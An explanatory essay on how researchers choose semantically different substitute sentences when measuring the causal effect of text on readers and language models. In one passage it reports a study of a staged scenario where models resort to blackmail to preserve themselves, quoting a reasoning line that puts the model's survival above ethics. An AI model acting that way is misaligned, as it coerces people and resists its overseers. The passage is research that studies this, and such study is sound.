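# How to define a semantically different alternative when intervening on natural language

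## What it means to replace a sentence and why sameness of meaning matters

A counterfactual edit is a change a researcher makes to a text to learn what would have happened if the text had been different. The researcher replaces a sentence or passage with other words, called the substitute, and compares the outcomes, such as a reader's opinion or a language model's answer to a question.

In simple cases, the substitute clearly differs in meaning from the original. *MindCraft* (2025), a paper on how concepts take shape inside neural networks, gives the example of a program that labels film reviews. The program labels "The movie was great" as positive, but the label becomes negative when "terrible" replaces "great". A sentence in the middle of a long argument has a vast number of possible substitutes, and for many of them, two careful readers could disagree about whether the meaning has changed.

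### How a language model continues a text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. For the opening "So long and thanks for", *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To write, the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities from the longer text. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The model repeats these steps until it produces a token that ends the response.

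Whatever the model writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next, so changing one sentence can alter every sentence after it. Each step also involves a random draw, so the same opening can end differently on different runs.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Developers now train models to produce one by default. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model ten hard mathematics problems, and its responses averaged 144 sentences. Each chain is one sample from the many the model could have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single sample is not enough to show what caused the answer. The paper instead uses resampling, which means having the model write again from a chosen point many times and recording each outcome. Each continuation, up to the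 final answer, is called a rollout.

Bogdan and colleagues used 100 rollouts for each sentence they studied. With 100 rollouts, a proportion near one half has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two texts may be due to chance.

### A running example

Bogdan and colleagues gave a model the problem of finding how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each of the last four digits takes four bits, but the leading 6 takes only three, because 6 is 0110 in four bits and a number does not begin with a zero. That gives 3 + 4 × 4 = 19, one fewer than the 20 bits of five full four-bit digits. Converting to decimal gives the same result, because the number is 419,430, which lies between 2^18 (262,144) and 2^19 (524,288), and every number in that range has 19 bits. The model first settled on 20 and reached 19 only after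 it converted the number to decimal.

Suppose the model has just written, "Each base-16 digit takes four bits, so the answer is 20." This sentence and the five substitutes below are made up for illustration.

| Name | Substitute | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Every hexadecimal digit needs four binary digits, which makes 20 in total." | Same claim in other words |
| Negation | "Each base-16 digit takes four bits, so the answer is not 20." | Rejects 20 and offers no other number |
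| Correction | "The leading 6 takes three bits and the other digits take four, so the answer is 19." | Gives the right answer |
| Change of plan | "Let me convert to decimal first." | Starts another method and gives no answer yet |
| Filler | "Number systems have a long history." | Has no bearing on the problem |

To measure what the original sentence does, the researcher keeps everything before it and has the model continue the text 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times with a substitute. The measured effect is the difference between the two conditions in the share of rollouts that end in 19. The model must write the later text afresh in both conditions, because if the old continuation stayed, the correction might stand directly before a sentence that repeats the answer 20.

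The result depends on the substitute. The original sentence will probably look very harmful compared with the correction, because the correction gives the model the right answer. Comparing the original with the filler measures the effect of announcing 20 rather than announcing nothing. Comparing it with the change of plan tests whether the shortcut leads the model away from a method that works. If the substitute is the paraphrase, any change in the answers comes from wording or chance. A report of "the effect of the sentence" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher names the substitute.

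With several substitutes, researchers usually report an average effect:

average effect = Σ w(t) × [Y(original) − Y(t)]

Here Y is the outcome, such as the share of rollouts that end in 19, t runs over the substitutes, and w(t) is the weight of substitute t. The weights add up to 1. The substitutes and their weights form the counterfactual distribution, and changing the weights can change the result even when every rollout stays the same.

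The average can also run over the surrounding text. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) studies how features of a text, such as humour, affect readers. Funny film scripts also tend to be optimistic, so a plain comparison of funny and unfunny scripts mixes the effects of humour and optimism. The paper defines the isolated effect as the average difference in outcome between texts with the feature and texts without it, when the rest of the text follows the same distribution in both groups. If the rest instead follows its natural distribution in each group, the difference also includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies humour.

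### Putting a number on the change

When a question has more than two possible answers, one difference in percentages cannot describe the whole shift. Many researchers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same set of answers:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) × ln[P(k) / Q(k)]

The sum runs over the possible answers k. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, a paper on measuring the effects of edits to prompts, mention a model whose probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 after an edit. With the original distribution as P:

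0.95 × ln(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.15) = 0.106 − 0.055 = 0.051

Swapping the two distributions changes the result from 0.051 to 0.070. Yang and colleagues put the original text's distribution first, while Bogdan and colleagues put the substitute's first, so a reader who compares figures across papers has to check the order.

Small samples create a further difficulty. Suppose all 100 rollouts with the original sentence end in 20, and a few with the substitute end in 19. If the original's distribution comes second in the formula, its zero frequency for 19 becomes a divisor and the divergence is infinite. The analyst then has to adjust the zero counts, and the adjustment affects the result.

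A simpler measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer changes. It misses the shift from 0.95 to 0.85 because "yes" remains the more likely answer. The Kullback-Leibler divergence detects that shift but not its direction, because it is positive for both a move towards 19 and a move away from it. When there are only two outcomes, subtracting the probabilities preserves the direction. Macar and colleagues did this when they studied a model that decided whether to invite job candidates to an interview.

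### What could count as the same meaning

Under the strictest everyday test, two words are synonyms if one can replace the other in any sentence without changing the situations in which the sentence would be true. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that "water" and "H2O" pass this test, yet "H2O" would be out of place in a hiking guide. Under one principle in linguistics, any difference in form comes with some difference in meaning, so no two sentences mean exactly the same thing. Researchers therefore have to state the criterion by which they count one sentence as a paraphrase of another.

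One criterion is entailment. A sentence entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "The answer is 20" entails "the answer is more than 15", but not the reverse. Two sentences that entail each other make the same claim, as the original sentence and its paraphrase do in the running example. The negation and the correction both contradict the original. The change of plan is harder to classify, since a proposal to convert to decimal is neither true nor false. A looser version of entailment requires only that a reader would infer the second sentence from the first, and a reader might well infer from the proposal that 20 is not yet the model's final answer.

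Another criterion uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts can be compared as vectors. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

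In the textbook's example, the numbers are counts of how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near a given word. "Information" has (5, 3982, 3325), "digital" has (5, 1683, 1670) and "cherry" has (442, 8, 2). The cosine similarity is 0.996 between "information" and "digital" and 0.018 between "information" and "cherry". Modern embeddings come from neural networks, and their individual numbers have no such simple interpretation. The model Bogdan and colleagues used to compare sentences turns each sentence into 384 numbers.

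### Two ways to mislabel a substitute

Any criterion will sometimes mislabel a substitute. A missed difference is when it labels a substitute as the same in meaning although the meaning differs. The negation in the running example is at risk of this error because it repeats the original sentence and adds only one word. A spurious difference is when the criterion labels a paraphrase as different in meaning. The paraphrase in the example is at risk of this error because it swaps "base-16" for "hexadecimal" and "bits" for "binary digits".

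The two errors distort results differently. Suppose a researcher wants to compare a sentence only with substitutes that differ in meaning, as Bogdan and his co-authors do in their measure of counterfactual importance. Spurious differences let in paraphrases, which usually don't change the answer. If the true average effect is 40 percentage points and a quarter of the substitutes are paraphrases with no effect, the researcher will measure 30. Missed differences remove substitutes that belonged in the comparison, which raises the estimate if those substitutes had smaller effects than the rest and lowers it if they had larger ones.

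The base-16 problem shows how hard it can be to judge whether two sentences differ in meaning. By the measure of Bogdan and colleagues, the most important sentence in the model's chain of thought proposed working out the number in decimal and then counting the bits. They list five sentences that the model produced at the same point on other runs. One proposed starting from the binary form of the first digit, and that run ended in a wrong answer. Another was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", which is nearly the same plan as the original, and that run ended in the right answer. If this sentence counts as different, its success makes the original look less important than it was. Bogdan and colleagues do not say whether their similarity filter counted it as different.

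Mislabelling causes a different problem when paraphrases serve as the control. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they instead kept the gender and automatically reworded one sentence in each question, the answer changed in 14.1%, a rate they could not statistically distinguish from the first. These figures give no reason to call the model especially sensitive to gender, but that conclusion depends on the rewordings being real paraphrases. If some of them dropped a symptom or altered its severity, part of the 14.1% would be a reasonable response to new medical facts, and the control rate would be too high.

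### Who needs the judgement

People who estimate the effects of text on readers or models need to know how two texts differ in meaning so that they attribute an effect to the right cause. Lin and colleagues mention machine-written texts that contain factual errors and are also inflammatory. If an edit corrects the errors and also softens the tone, researchers cannot tell which change affected readers' beliefs. People who test explanations need to recognise an idea when it is reworded. Macar and colleagues studied a staged scenario where models resort to blackmail, and asked whether sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" influenced the decision. Models often restate an idea after a researcher removes it, so the team had to check every later sentence for the same content before they could say that it was gone. They found that removing the content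 completely had a negligible effect on the decision. People who want to change a model's behaviour need to insert text with a particular meaning. In the same study, the team tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or an ethical concern. They let the model propose candidates and used embeddings to pick those with the intended meaning. If a chosen sentence did not express doubt, its failure to stop the blackmail would not be evidence about the effect of doubt.

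## Deciding which differences in meaning count

Two sentences can make the same claim but differ in emphasis, formality or what a reader infers from them. Researchers have no standard criterion for deciding which of these differences count. Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024) found no universally accepted definition of a paraphrase. Their paper, *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, lists 25 paraphrasing tasks, from simplifying a text to hiding who wrote it.

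### Five criteria

Two sentences mean the same under the criterion of truth conditions if they are true in exactly the same possible situations. Dras loosened this criterion in *Reluctant Paraphrase*, for a program that edits texts to meet limits on length or readability. Two sentences are paraphrases there if one of them is true in every situation where the other is true. "There was a girl in the corner" is therefore a paraphrase of "There was a girl standing in the corner", although it is also true if the girl is sitting or dancing. Dras treated a larger gap between the two sets of situations as a larger change, and scored changes of emphasis separately.

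Truth conditions work badly in mathematics. A true mathematical statement is true in every possible situation, so by this criterion all such statements mean the same thing. Berto and Hornischer (2023), in *Cognitive synonymy*, give the examples "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" and "7 + 5 = 12", but only the first is about triangles. In the running example, the claims that base-16 66666 has 20 bits and that it has 21 bits are both false in every possible situation, so by this criterion the two wrong answers also mean the same thing. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the criterion and attributes such apparent counterexamples to fallible rules of thumb. Berto (2025), in *Saying the Same Thing*, replies that there are any number of sentence pairs that are true in the same situations but say different things. An experiment on mathematical reasoning needs a finer criterion, whoever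 is right about meaning in general.

Mutual entailment has the same weakness under the strict definition of entailment, but not under the looser one, because no reader would infer 21 bits from 20. Researchers have often equated mutual entailment with paraphrase. *Paraphrasing, Textual Entailment, and Semantic Similarity Above Word Level* (Kovatchev, 2022) reports a test of that assumption by Darina Gold, Kovatchev and Torsten Zesch. They had ten people judge each of 520 sentence pairs, asking in separate tasks whether the two sentences had approximately the same meaning and whether one made the other true.

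A majority called 160 of the pairs paraphrases. Of these, 64% were mutual entailments, 28% were entailments in one direction only, and 8% were not entailments at all. One pair in the last group consisted of the claim that girls everywhere have a "higher chance of getting a good school education" and the claim that they get one. Conversely, 94% of the mutual entailments counted as paraphrases. A researcher who requires mutual entailment will therefore reject about a third of the pairs that people accept as paraphrases. That share depends on the instructions, which in this study asked only for approximately the same meaning.

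One criterion treats two sentences as equivalent if they are approximate paraphrases. Rahul Bhagat and Eduard Hovy argued in 2013 that paraphrases need only convey similar meanings in different words. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning*, start from that definition and list 24 types of paraphrase, some of which change the facts. In one example, a company that "bought" its competitors becomes one that "intends to buy" them. Gohsen and colleagues accept a change from a pound of rice at about one dollar to half a kilo at about one euro fifty, because it adapts the sentence for European readers. This definition suits plagiarism detection, where a copied sentence still matters if its details have been altered, but it is too loose for most experiments. A model that changes its answer when "bought" becomes "intends to buy" may be responding correctly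 to the change in meaning.

A researcher can also compare what a reader would conclude from each sentence in its context. Berto and Hornischer call two sentences cognitive synonyms for a person if they play the same role in that person's thinking. For example, the person draws the same conclusions from supposing either one, and revises the same beliefs on learning either one. The relation depends on what the person knows. "Groundhogs are rodents" and "Woodchucks are rodents" are cognitive synonyms for most zoologists, but not for someone who has never learned that both names refer to the same animal. Berto and Hornischer also describe series in which each sentence is a cognitive synonym of the next, but the first is not a cognitive synonym of the last. A researcher who rewords a sentence several times should therefore compare every version with the original, not only with the previous one.

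The remaining criterion is the sentence's role in the task. The researcher lists the questions about the text that a correct answer depends on, and treats two sentences as the same if they settle those questions in the same way. Hornischer (2020) similarly holds that, in logic, which sentences should count as equivalent depends on what one is modelling. For example, replacing "wherefore" with "why" removes some of the evidence if the task is to work out when someone wrote a text, but makes no relevant difference if the task is to answer the question in the text.

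### The criteria applied to six pairs

The table applies each criterion to six pairs of sentences. The last column names one possible task for each pair, and a different task could reverse the entry.

| Pair | Truth conditions | Mutual entailment | Approximate paraphrase | Implications in context | Role in a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You must rest." / "You should rest." | Different | One way only | Same | Often the same from a doctor, different in a contract | Different, if the task is to decide whether someone broke a rule |
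| "Why did he go?" / "Wherefore did he go?" | Not true or false, but the same answers fit | Does not apply to questions | Same | Same request, but "wherefore" suggests an old text | Different, if the task is to date the text |
| "The fever began three days ago." / "The fever began four days ago." | Different | No, they conflict | Same under loose definitions | Usually the same | Same, unless a treatment rule draws a line between three and four days |
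| "The nurse gave the dose." / "The dose was given by the nurse." | Same | Yes | Same | Same facts, different emphasis | Same, if the task is to identify who gave the dose |
| "My chihuahua is sick." / "My dog is sick." | Different | One way only | Same | Same for a listener who knows the dog | Different, if the task is to choose a dose by body weight |
| "He kicked the bucket." / "He died." | Same, if the first is an idiom | Yes, if the first is an idiom | Same | Same fact, but the idiom sounds flippant | Different, if the task is to judge a letter of condolence |

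The last two pairs come from *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025). Wahle points out that "chihuahua" and "dog" are interchangeable only in some contexts, since a person who dislikes chihuahuas may love other dogs. "Can you pass the salt?" and "Please pass me the salt" are a question and a request, so they cannot be compared by their truth conditions, but at the dinner table people use both to ask for the salt.

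Changing a sentence from active to passive can alter the facts it describes, even though this looks like the safest change. "Every student read one book" allows each student a different book, while "One book was read by every student" suggests a single book. Even when the facts stay the same, the emphasis may change. Dras measured emphasis by counting the questions a sentence can answer. "The balcony drew Ryan", shortened from one of Dras's examples, can answer "What happened?" or "What drew Ryan?", whereas "It was the balcony that drew Ryan" can answer only the second.

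For most experiments, the role in the task is the best main criterion because it is the only one of the five that depends on what the researcher wants to measure. It requires a good understanding of the task and is hard to apply to open-ended conversation, where nobody can list all the relevant questions in advance. Mutual entailment is then a useful second check because it catches factual changes that the list may have missed.

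### Whether exact synonyms exist

Some philosophers have argued that no two expressions are exact synonyms, in which case every substitute differs in meaning from the original. Nelson Goodman reached this conclusion in "On Likeness of Meaning" (1949), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) recounts. Goodman wanted to define meaning by the things a term applies to, but "unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing and yet differ in meaning. He therefore also considered compounds such as "picture of a unicorn" and "picture of a centaur", which apply to different things. On his account, two terms mean the same only if they apply to the same things and their corresponding compounds do too.

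No two terms pass this test. The phrase "a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a bachelor-description but not an unmarried-man-description, and anyone can build a similar phrase for any two terms. Goodman accepted this result and treated likeness of meaning as a matter of degree. He counted two terms as more alike if only uninteresting compounds separate them. Heydrich objects in *A reconception of meaning* that the proof in effect relies on contexts that quote the words, and Goodman had ruled out such contexts.

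Benson Mates raised a different doubt in "Synonymity" (1950), which Rattan and Durand (2022) discuss in *Mates and the hierarchy* with Hilary Putnam's example of "Greeks" and "Hellenes". The sentence "Nobody doubts that anyone who thinks the Greeks won thinks the Greeks won" is true. Replacing the last "Greeks" with "Hellenes" seems to make it false, because somebody might well doubt that anyone who thinks the Greeks won thinks the Hellenes won. If synonyms can always replace each other without turning a truth into a falsehood, then "Greeks" and "Hellenes" are not synonyms, and Putnam concluded that no other two terms are either. Rattan and Durand answer by distinguishing weaker and stronger kinds of synonymy, so that two words can contribute the same thing to a plain sentence but not to a report of what people believe about other people's beliefs.

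An experiment does not depend on the outcome of this debate, because it only needs expressions to be interchangeable for its own purpose. A test of whether a model can count bits needs "bits" and "binary digits" to be interchangeable in that problem, and it is unaffected if they differ only in sentences about who doubts what. Berto and Hornischer note that linguists often regard absolute synonymy as merely theoretical, because nobody can test it, and work with cognitive synonymy instead. But expressions that are interchangeable for one purpose may not be for another. If the task is to predict what a character in a story believes, replacing "Greeks" with "Hellenes" may change the correct answer.

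Stating the purpose also settles whether the two sentences from the base-16 problem count as different. Both sentences were proposals to convert to decimal, but only the original included counting the bits afterwards. They count as the same if the researcher wants to know whether the choice of method matters, but as different if the researcher wants to know whether planning the second step in advance helps.

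### Why a changed output cannot be the criterion

If a researcher calls a substitute different in meaning whenever the model's answer changes, the effect follows from the definition and isn't evidence of anything. Suppose rewording changes 141 of 1,000 answers, close to the rate that Yang and colleagues found for medical questions. Under this rule, those 141 rewordings count as different in meaning and the other 859 as paraphrases, so the researcher can report that every difference in meaning changed the answer and no paraphrase did. The researcher could report the same for any model, including one that picks its answers at random.

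The rule would also hide errors. Gohsen and colleagues describe a program that correctly labels "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as negative but labels "In watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure" as positive. If the change of label proved a change of meaning, the program would have made no mistake.

Judging a difference by its role in the task avoids this circularity because that role concerns what a correct answer depends on. A doctor can judge whether a symptom bears on a diagnosis without running the model. Cognitive synonymy avoids it only if the standard is set by the conclusions of a reader other than the model under test. Researchers should therefore label the substitutes before they see the outcomes. If a surprising result later leads them to recheck the labels, they should recheck all of them, since correcting only the surprising cases would make the labels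 depend on the outcomes again.

### Compared with what

The measured effect of a sentence depends on what replaces it. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argued in *Contrastive Causation* (2005) that every causal claim involves such a comparison. On his view, a causal claim has four parts: one event rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. In everyday speech, people usually leave the alternatives unstated and rely on context to supply them.

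A researcher needs to specify an alternative outcome as well as a substitute sentence, because a sentence might make the model more likely to answer 20 than 19 without affecting whether it finishes its answer.

Other philosophers hold that causation relates only two events, and that contrasts are part of the explanations people give. The dispute matters little to experimenters, because every effect they measure is a difference between two conditions.

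The choice of contrast also matters for a patient's gender in a medical question, where "female" can be contrasted with "male" or with no stated gender. If the patient has pain in the lower abdomen, changing "male" to "female" adds diseases of the ovaries to the possible causes and removes diseases of the prostate. Adding "female" where no gender was stated only removes possible causes.

### One change, several versions

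A researcher who has settled on "female rather than male" must still decide how to make the change. They can replace "man", "he" and "his" throughout the description, where the information is spread over many small words, or change a single prominent line that reads "Patient gender: male". Replacing pronouns can leave a contradiction, such as a woman with an enlarged prostate.

Epidemiologists have long faced this difficulty. The question in the title of Miguel Hernán's paper "Does water kill?" (2016) has no answer until someone specifies how much water, how it reaches the person, and what the alternative is. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004) used the term "ambiguous manipulation" for interventions like raising total cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of a harmful kind and a kind then thought to protect against heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which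 kind rises.

Yang and colleagues apply this reasoning to prompts. The assumption that all versions of a treatment produce the same outcome is called treatment variation irrelevance. When it fails, "the effect of gender" has no single value. Anyone can list the words changed by an edit to the gender in a prompt, but it is unclear how much else changed, because each edit also alters the vocabulary, grammar and statistical patterns of the text. Yang and colleagues therefore describe every such edit as a compound treatment.

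Suppose that changing the pronouns alters the diagnosis in 6 of 100 cases and changing the label alters it in 16. With equal weights, the average is 11. Suppose also that 80% of real descriptions reveal gender through pronouns and 20% through a label. If the weights match those shares, the average is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 16 = 8. All four figures are correct, but they measure different effects.

Tyler VanderWeele and Hernán's work on versions of treatment offers three remedies, which Yang and colleagues carry over to language models:

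- **Narrow the intervention.** The researcher specifies the change so closely that the remaining versions should all have the same effect, for example "replace 'male' with 'female' in the gender line". The result is precise, but it need not hold for pronouns.
- **Vary the wording.** The researcher makes the change in several ways and shows that the effect stays about the same. This supports a broader claim, though only as far as the chosen versions represent the rest.
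- **Average over versions.** The researcher states the versions and their weights and reports the mean. The mean can hide a conflict: if the label raises a probability by 10 points and the pronouns lower it by 10, the average is zero.

Yang and colleagues use a form of averaging and compare the targeted edit with harmless rewording. They state that their tests measure an average effect over the wordings they used, not the effect of gender itself. No description of a change can exclude every version of it, since even a one-word edit can appear in many different texts. A workable standard is to specify the change precisely enough that the remaining versions are unlikely to matter for the task, and to report the result for each version before averaging.

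### Writing down the contrast

Researchers can record these choices on a short form before editing any text. The entries below are for the running example, with the change of plan as the substitute.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | "Each base-16 digit takes four bits, so the answer is 20." |
| Contrast in the text | Announces 20 after counting four bits per digit, rather than proposing a conversion to decimal |
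| Contrast in the outcome | Final answer of 19, rather than any other answer or none |
| Criterion of sameness | Two sentences are the same if they use the same method and announce the same answer, or if they use the same method and announce none |
| Versions and weights | "Let me convert to decimal first."; "I'll write the number in decimal before anything else."; "Converting to decimal seems a good way to start."; one third each |
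| Excluded substitutes | Any sentence that gives 19, mentions that the leading 6 takes three bits, or rejects 20 |
| Kept the same | The problem, all text before the sentence, and the model's settings; the model writes all later text afresh |
| Who checks the substitutes | Two people who have not seen the rollouts |

The entry for the contrast in the text shows a limit of this design. The change of plan differs from the original in two ways, since it proposes another method and does not announce an answer. If more rollouts reach 19, the researcher cannot tell which difference caused the increase. A second form could use the substitute "Each base-16 digit takes four bits, so let me count the digits", which keeps the method and removes only the announced answer.

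## Choosing which substitutes to average over

After writing down a contrast, researchers need sentences that fit it. They can edit the original by hand, have a language model rewrite it, sample again from the model under study, or look for existing texts written by people. Each source produces some substitutes often and others rarely or never, so the choice of source also sets the weights in the average.

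### How the weights change the result

The table below shows invented results from testing the base-16 sentence against four of its substitutes. Under the formula given earlier, each effect is negative because the original sentence lowers the chance of a right answer, but the table omits the minus signs.

| Sentence | Chance of ending in 19 | Effect of the original | What the comparison measures |
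|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | | |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.30 | The cost of accepting 20 rather than rejecting it |
| Correction | 0.95 | 0.65 | The cost of announcing the wrong answer rather than the right one |
| Change of plan | 0.70 | 0.40 | The cost of announcing 20 rather than starting another method |
| Filler | 0.35 | 0.05 | The cost of announcing 20 rather than writing something irrelevant |

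With 100 rollouts for each sentence, the effect of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.07, so it may be due to chance.

If the researcher gives a weight of 0.2 to the negation, 0.1 to the correction and 0.7 to the change of plan, the average effect is:

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.405

If these weights are the rates at which the model writes each alternative when it does not announce 20, the result measures how much worse the model does after this sentence than after its usual alternatives. A model that corrects itself more often might have weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Its average effect would be 0.565, even if it reached 19 as often as the first model after each sentence. The gap of 0.16 between the two models would come entirely from the weights.

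### Six sources of substitutes

| Source | What sets the weights | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest edits | The number of words or characters changed | Whether a particular word or phrase matters | A small edit can change the meaning a little or a lot |
| Human-written edits | The instructions and the editors' habits | The effect of a described change, as people would make it | Slow and costly; editors may change more than they should |
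| Rewrites by a language model | The rewriting model and its prompt | The effect of the change together with the rewriter's style | The style may affect the outcome |
| Filler or deletion | The researcher's choice of one text, or none | The effect of having the content at all | Filler can look out of place |
| The model's own resamples | The model's probabilities at that point | The effect compared with what the model would otherwise write | Many resamples are paraphrases, and some important alternatives are rare |
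| Naturally occurring texts | How common each text is in the collection | The difference between real texts with and without a feature | Other features differ too |

The size of an edit is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. In the running example, changing "20" to "21" alters one character and replaces one wrong answer with another, while changing "20" to "19" alters two characters and gives the right answer.

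Human editors can follow an instruction about meaning instead. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to rewrite each one as it would have read if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. An instruction might be to make the comment on the food negative or to remove it. The collection grew to 15,089 texts, and five people rated each text from one to five stars.

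In a toy example from the paper, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars. It gets two if the lobster is terrible instead, and three if the lobster isn't mentioned. Praising the lobster therefore adds two stars compared with criticizing it, but only one compared with not mentioning it. The choice of alternative makes no difference for the rude waiter, because the review gets five stars, the maximum, whether the editor makes the waiter friendly or leaves the waiter out.

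Abraham and colleagues measure the effect of a change on a program that rates reviews by subtracting its output for the original from its output for the edited version, then averaging over all pairs with the same change. They define the true effect as an average over every review the diner might have written about the altered meal. The measured effect uses one edit in each pair, so it partly reflects how the editors chose to carry out their instructions.

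Counterfactually augmented data is used to improve classifiers. Editors change a labelled text just enough to make a different label correct, and developers add the result to the training set. These edits help teach a classifier which words the label depends on. They are less suitable for estimating a typical effect, because editors look for any edit that changes the label, however rare it is in real texts.

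A language model can produce edits far more cheaply, but it may also make the text smoother or more formal. If the model rewrites only one of the two texts, this difference in style becomes an off-target change. Researchers can reduce this problem by having the model rewrite both texts, as a later section explains.

If a researcher deletes a sentence, a reader sees a shorter text. But if the researcher deletes the last sentence a model has written and lets the model continue, it writes another sentence in the gap, so deletion amounts to resampling. Suppose half of the new sentences give 20 again, with the same result as the original, and the other half follow the weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The effect of keeping the original sentence, rather than deleting it and letting the model choose freely, is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.405, or about 0.20. To recover the 0.405, the researcher must filter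 out the resamples that keep the original meaning.

Resampling has the advantage that its substitutes are on-policy, meaning the model could plausibly have written them at that point. A handwritten correction may be off-policy if the model almost never notices the mistake there. The 0.65 would then correctly measure what happens when someone inserts the correction, but we could learn little from it about the model's ordinary reasoning.

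Using naturally occurring texts as substitutes avoids artificial wording. As a baseline, Abraham and colleagues paired a review with another diner's real review that had the labels they wanted, such as negative food and positive service. But the other diner may also mention the price or a birthday party, and any such difference becomes part of the measured effect. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses both edited and matched reviews.

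### When the rest of the text changes too

The isolated effect that Lin and colleagues define keeps the distribution of the rest of the text the same whether or not the feature is present, while the natural effect lets that distribution change with the feature. To write both as formulas, let *a* be 1 if a text has the feature and 0 if it does not, let *r* be the rest of the text, and let Y(*a*, *r*) be a reader's response.

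natural effect = average of Y(1, *r*) over texts with the feature − average of Y(0, *r*) over texts without it

isolated effect = average of [Y(1, *r*) − Y(0, *r*)], with *r* drawn from one target distribution

Invented ratings for film scripts show how far apart the two can be:

| | Bleak script | Optimistic script |
|---|---|---|
| Not funny | 4 | 6 |
| Funny | 7 | 7 |

Suppose half of all scripts are funny, and 80% of the funny scripts but only 30% of the others are optimistic. Funny scripts average 7 and the others average 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6, so the natural effect is 2.4. This figure is useful to a producer who wants to know how much better funny scripts do as they are usually written.

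The isolated effect depends on the target, which is the set of scripts being averaged over. Humour adds 3 points to a bleak script and 1 point to an optimistic one. If the target is the full collection, where 55% of scripts are optimistic, the isolated effect is 0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 1 = 1.9. This is the average gain from making a script funny without changing its mood. If the target is only the funny scripts, 80% of which are optimistic, the effect is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, which is what those scripts would lose on average without their humour. Lin and colleagues define an isolated effect for each of these targets.

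*Text-Transport* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, defined the natural effect. Texts constructed for an experiment are often artificial, so the method estimates the effect in a more natural collection by giving more weight to the experimental texts that resemble those in the collection.

Weighting can also isolate a feature when there aren't funny and unfunny versions of each script. Each text gets a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability that a text with the same remaining content matches it in having or lacking the feature. In the example, 2 in 9 bleak scripts are funny, so each funny bleak script gets a weight of 4.5. Among optimistic scripts, 8 in 11 are funny, so each funny one gets a weight of 1.375. After weighting, 55% of the funny scripts and 55% of the unfunny scripts are optimistic, the same share as in the full collection.

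Lin and colleagues combine these weights with a statistical model that predicts the reader's response. The combined estimate is correct on average if either the weights or the predictions are correct. The method assumes that readers receive texts at random. It also assumes overlap, meaning that every version of the rest of the text can occur both with and without the feature.

No analysis can take account of every detail of a text, so researchers summarise everything except the feature being studied as a list of numbers. A short summary may omit things that affect readers, which makes the predictions less accurate, or lower in what Lin and colleagues call "fidelity". A long summary may reveal whether the feature is present, which weakens overlap. For example, if a funny script had only a 1% chance of being funny according to its summary, it counts 100 times, and a few such scripts can determine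 the result.

The paper measures fidelity by σ², the average squared error of the predictions, and overlap by ν², the average squared weight. Smaller is better for both. The largest possible bias from omitted information is proportional to σ × ν, so a longer summary lowers this limit only if σ shrinks by a larger factor than ν grows.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on five batches of 1,000 Amazon reviews. They generated artificial helpfulness scores from ten categories of words, so they knew each category's true effect. They then estimated the effect of one category at a time, summarising the rest of the review with two to nine of the others. With nine, the estimates came close to the truth, although for several categories they did not improve until the summary had more than about five. Longer summaries generally improved fidelity and worsened overlap. When the scores depended on the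 words in a more complicated way, the estimate for internet slang became less robust and moved away from the truth once the summary had more than six categories.

The other test used five batches of 1,012 Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their starting weight, and a clinical trial supplied the true effect. Four ways of summarising the posts gave estimates in the same direction as the trial. But every 95% confidence interval for the isolated effect included both the trial's result and zero, so the estimates don't establish which drug worked better. The Amazon results show that the method works when simple word categories determine the outcome, but the Reddit results are much weaker evidence that it works on ordinary text.

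### Reusing the model's random draws

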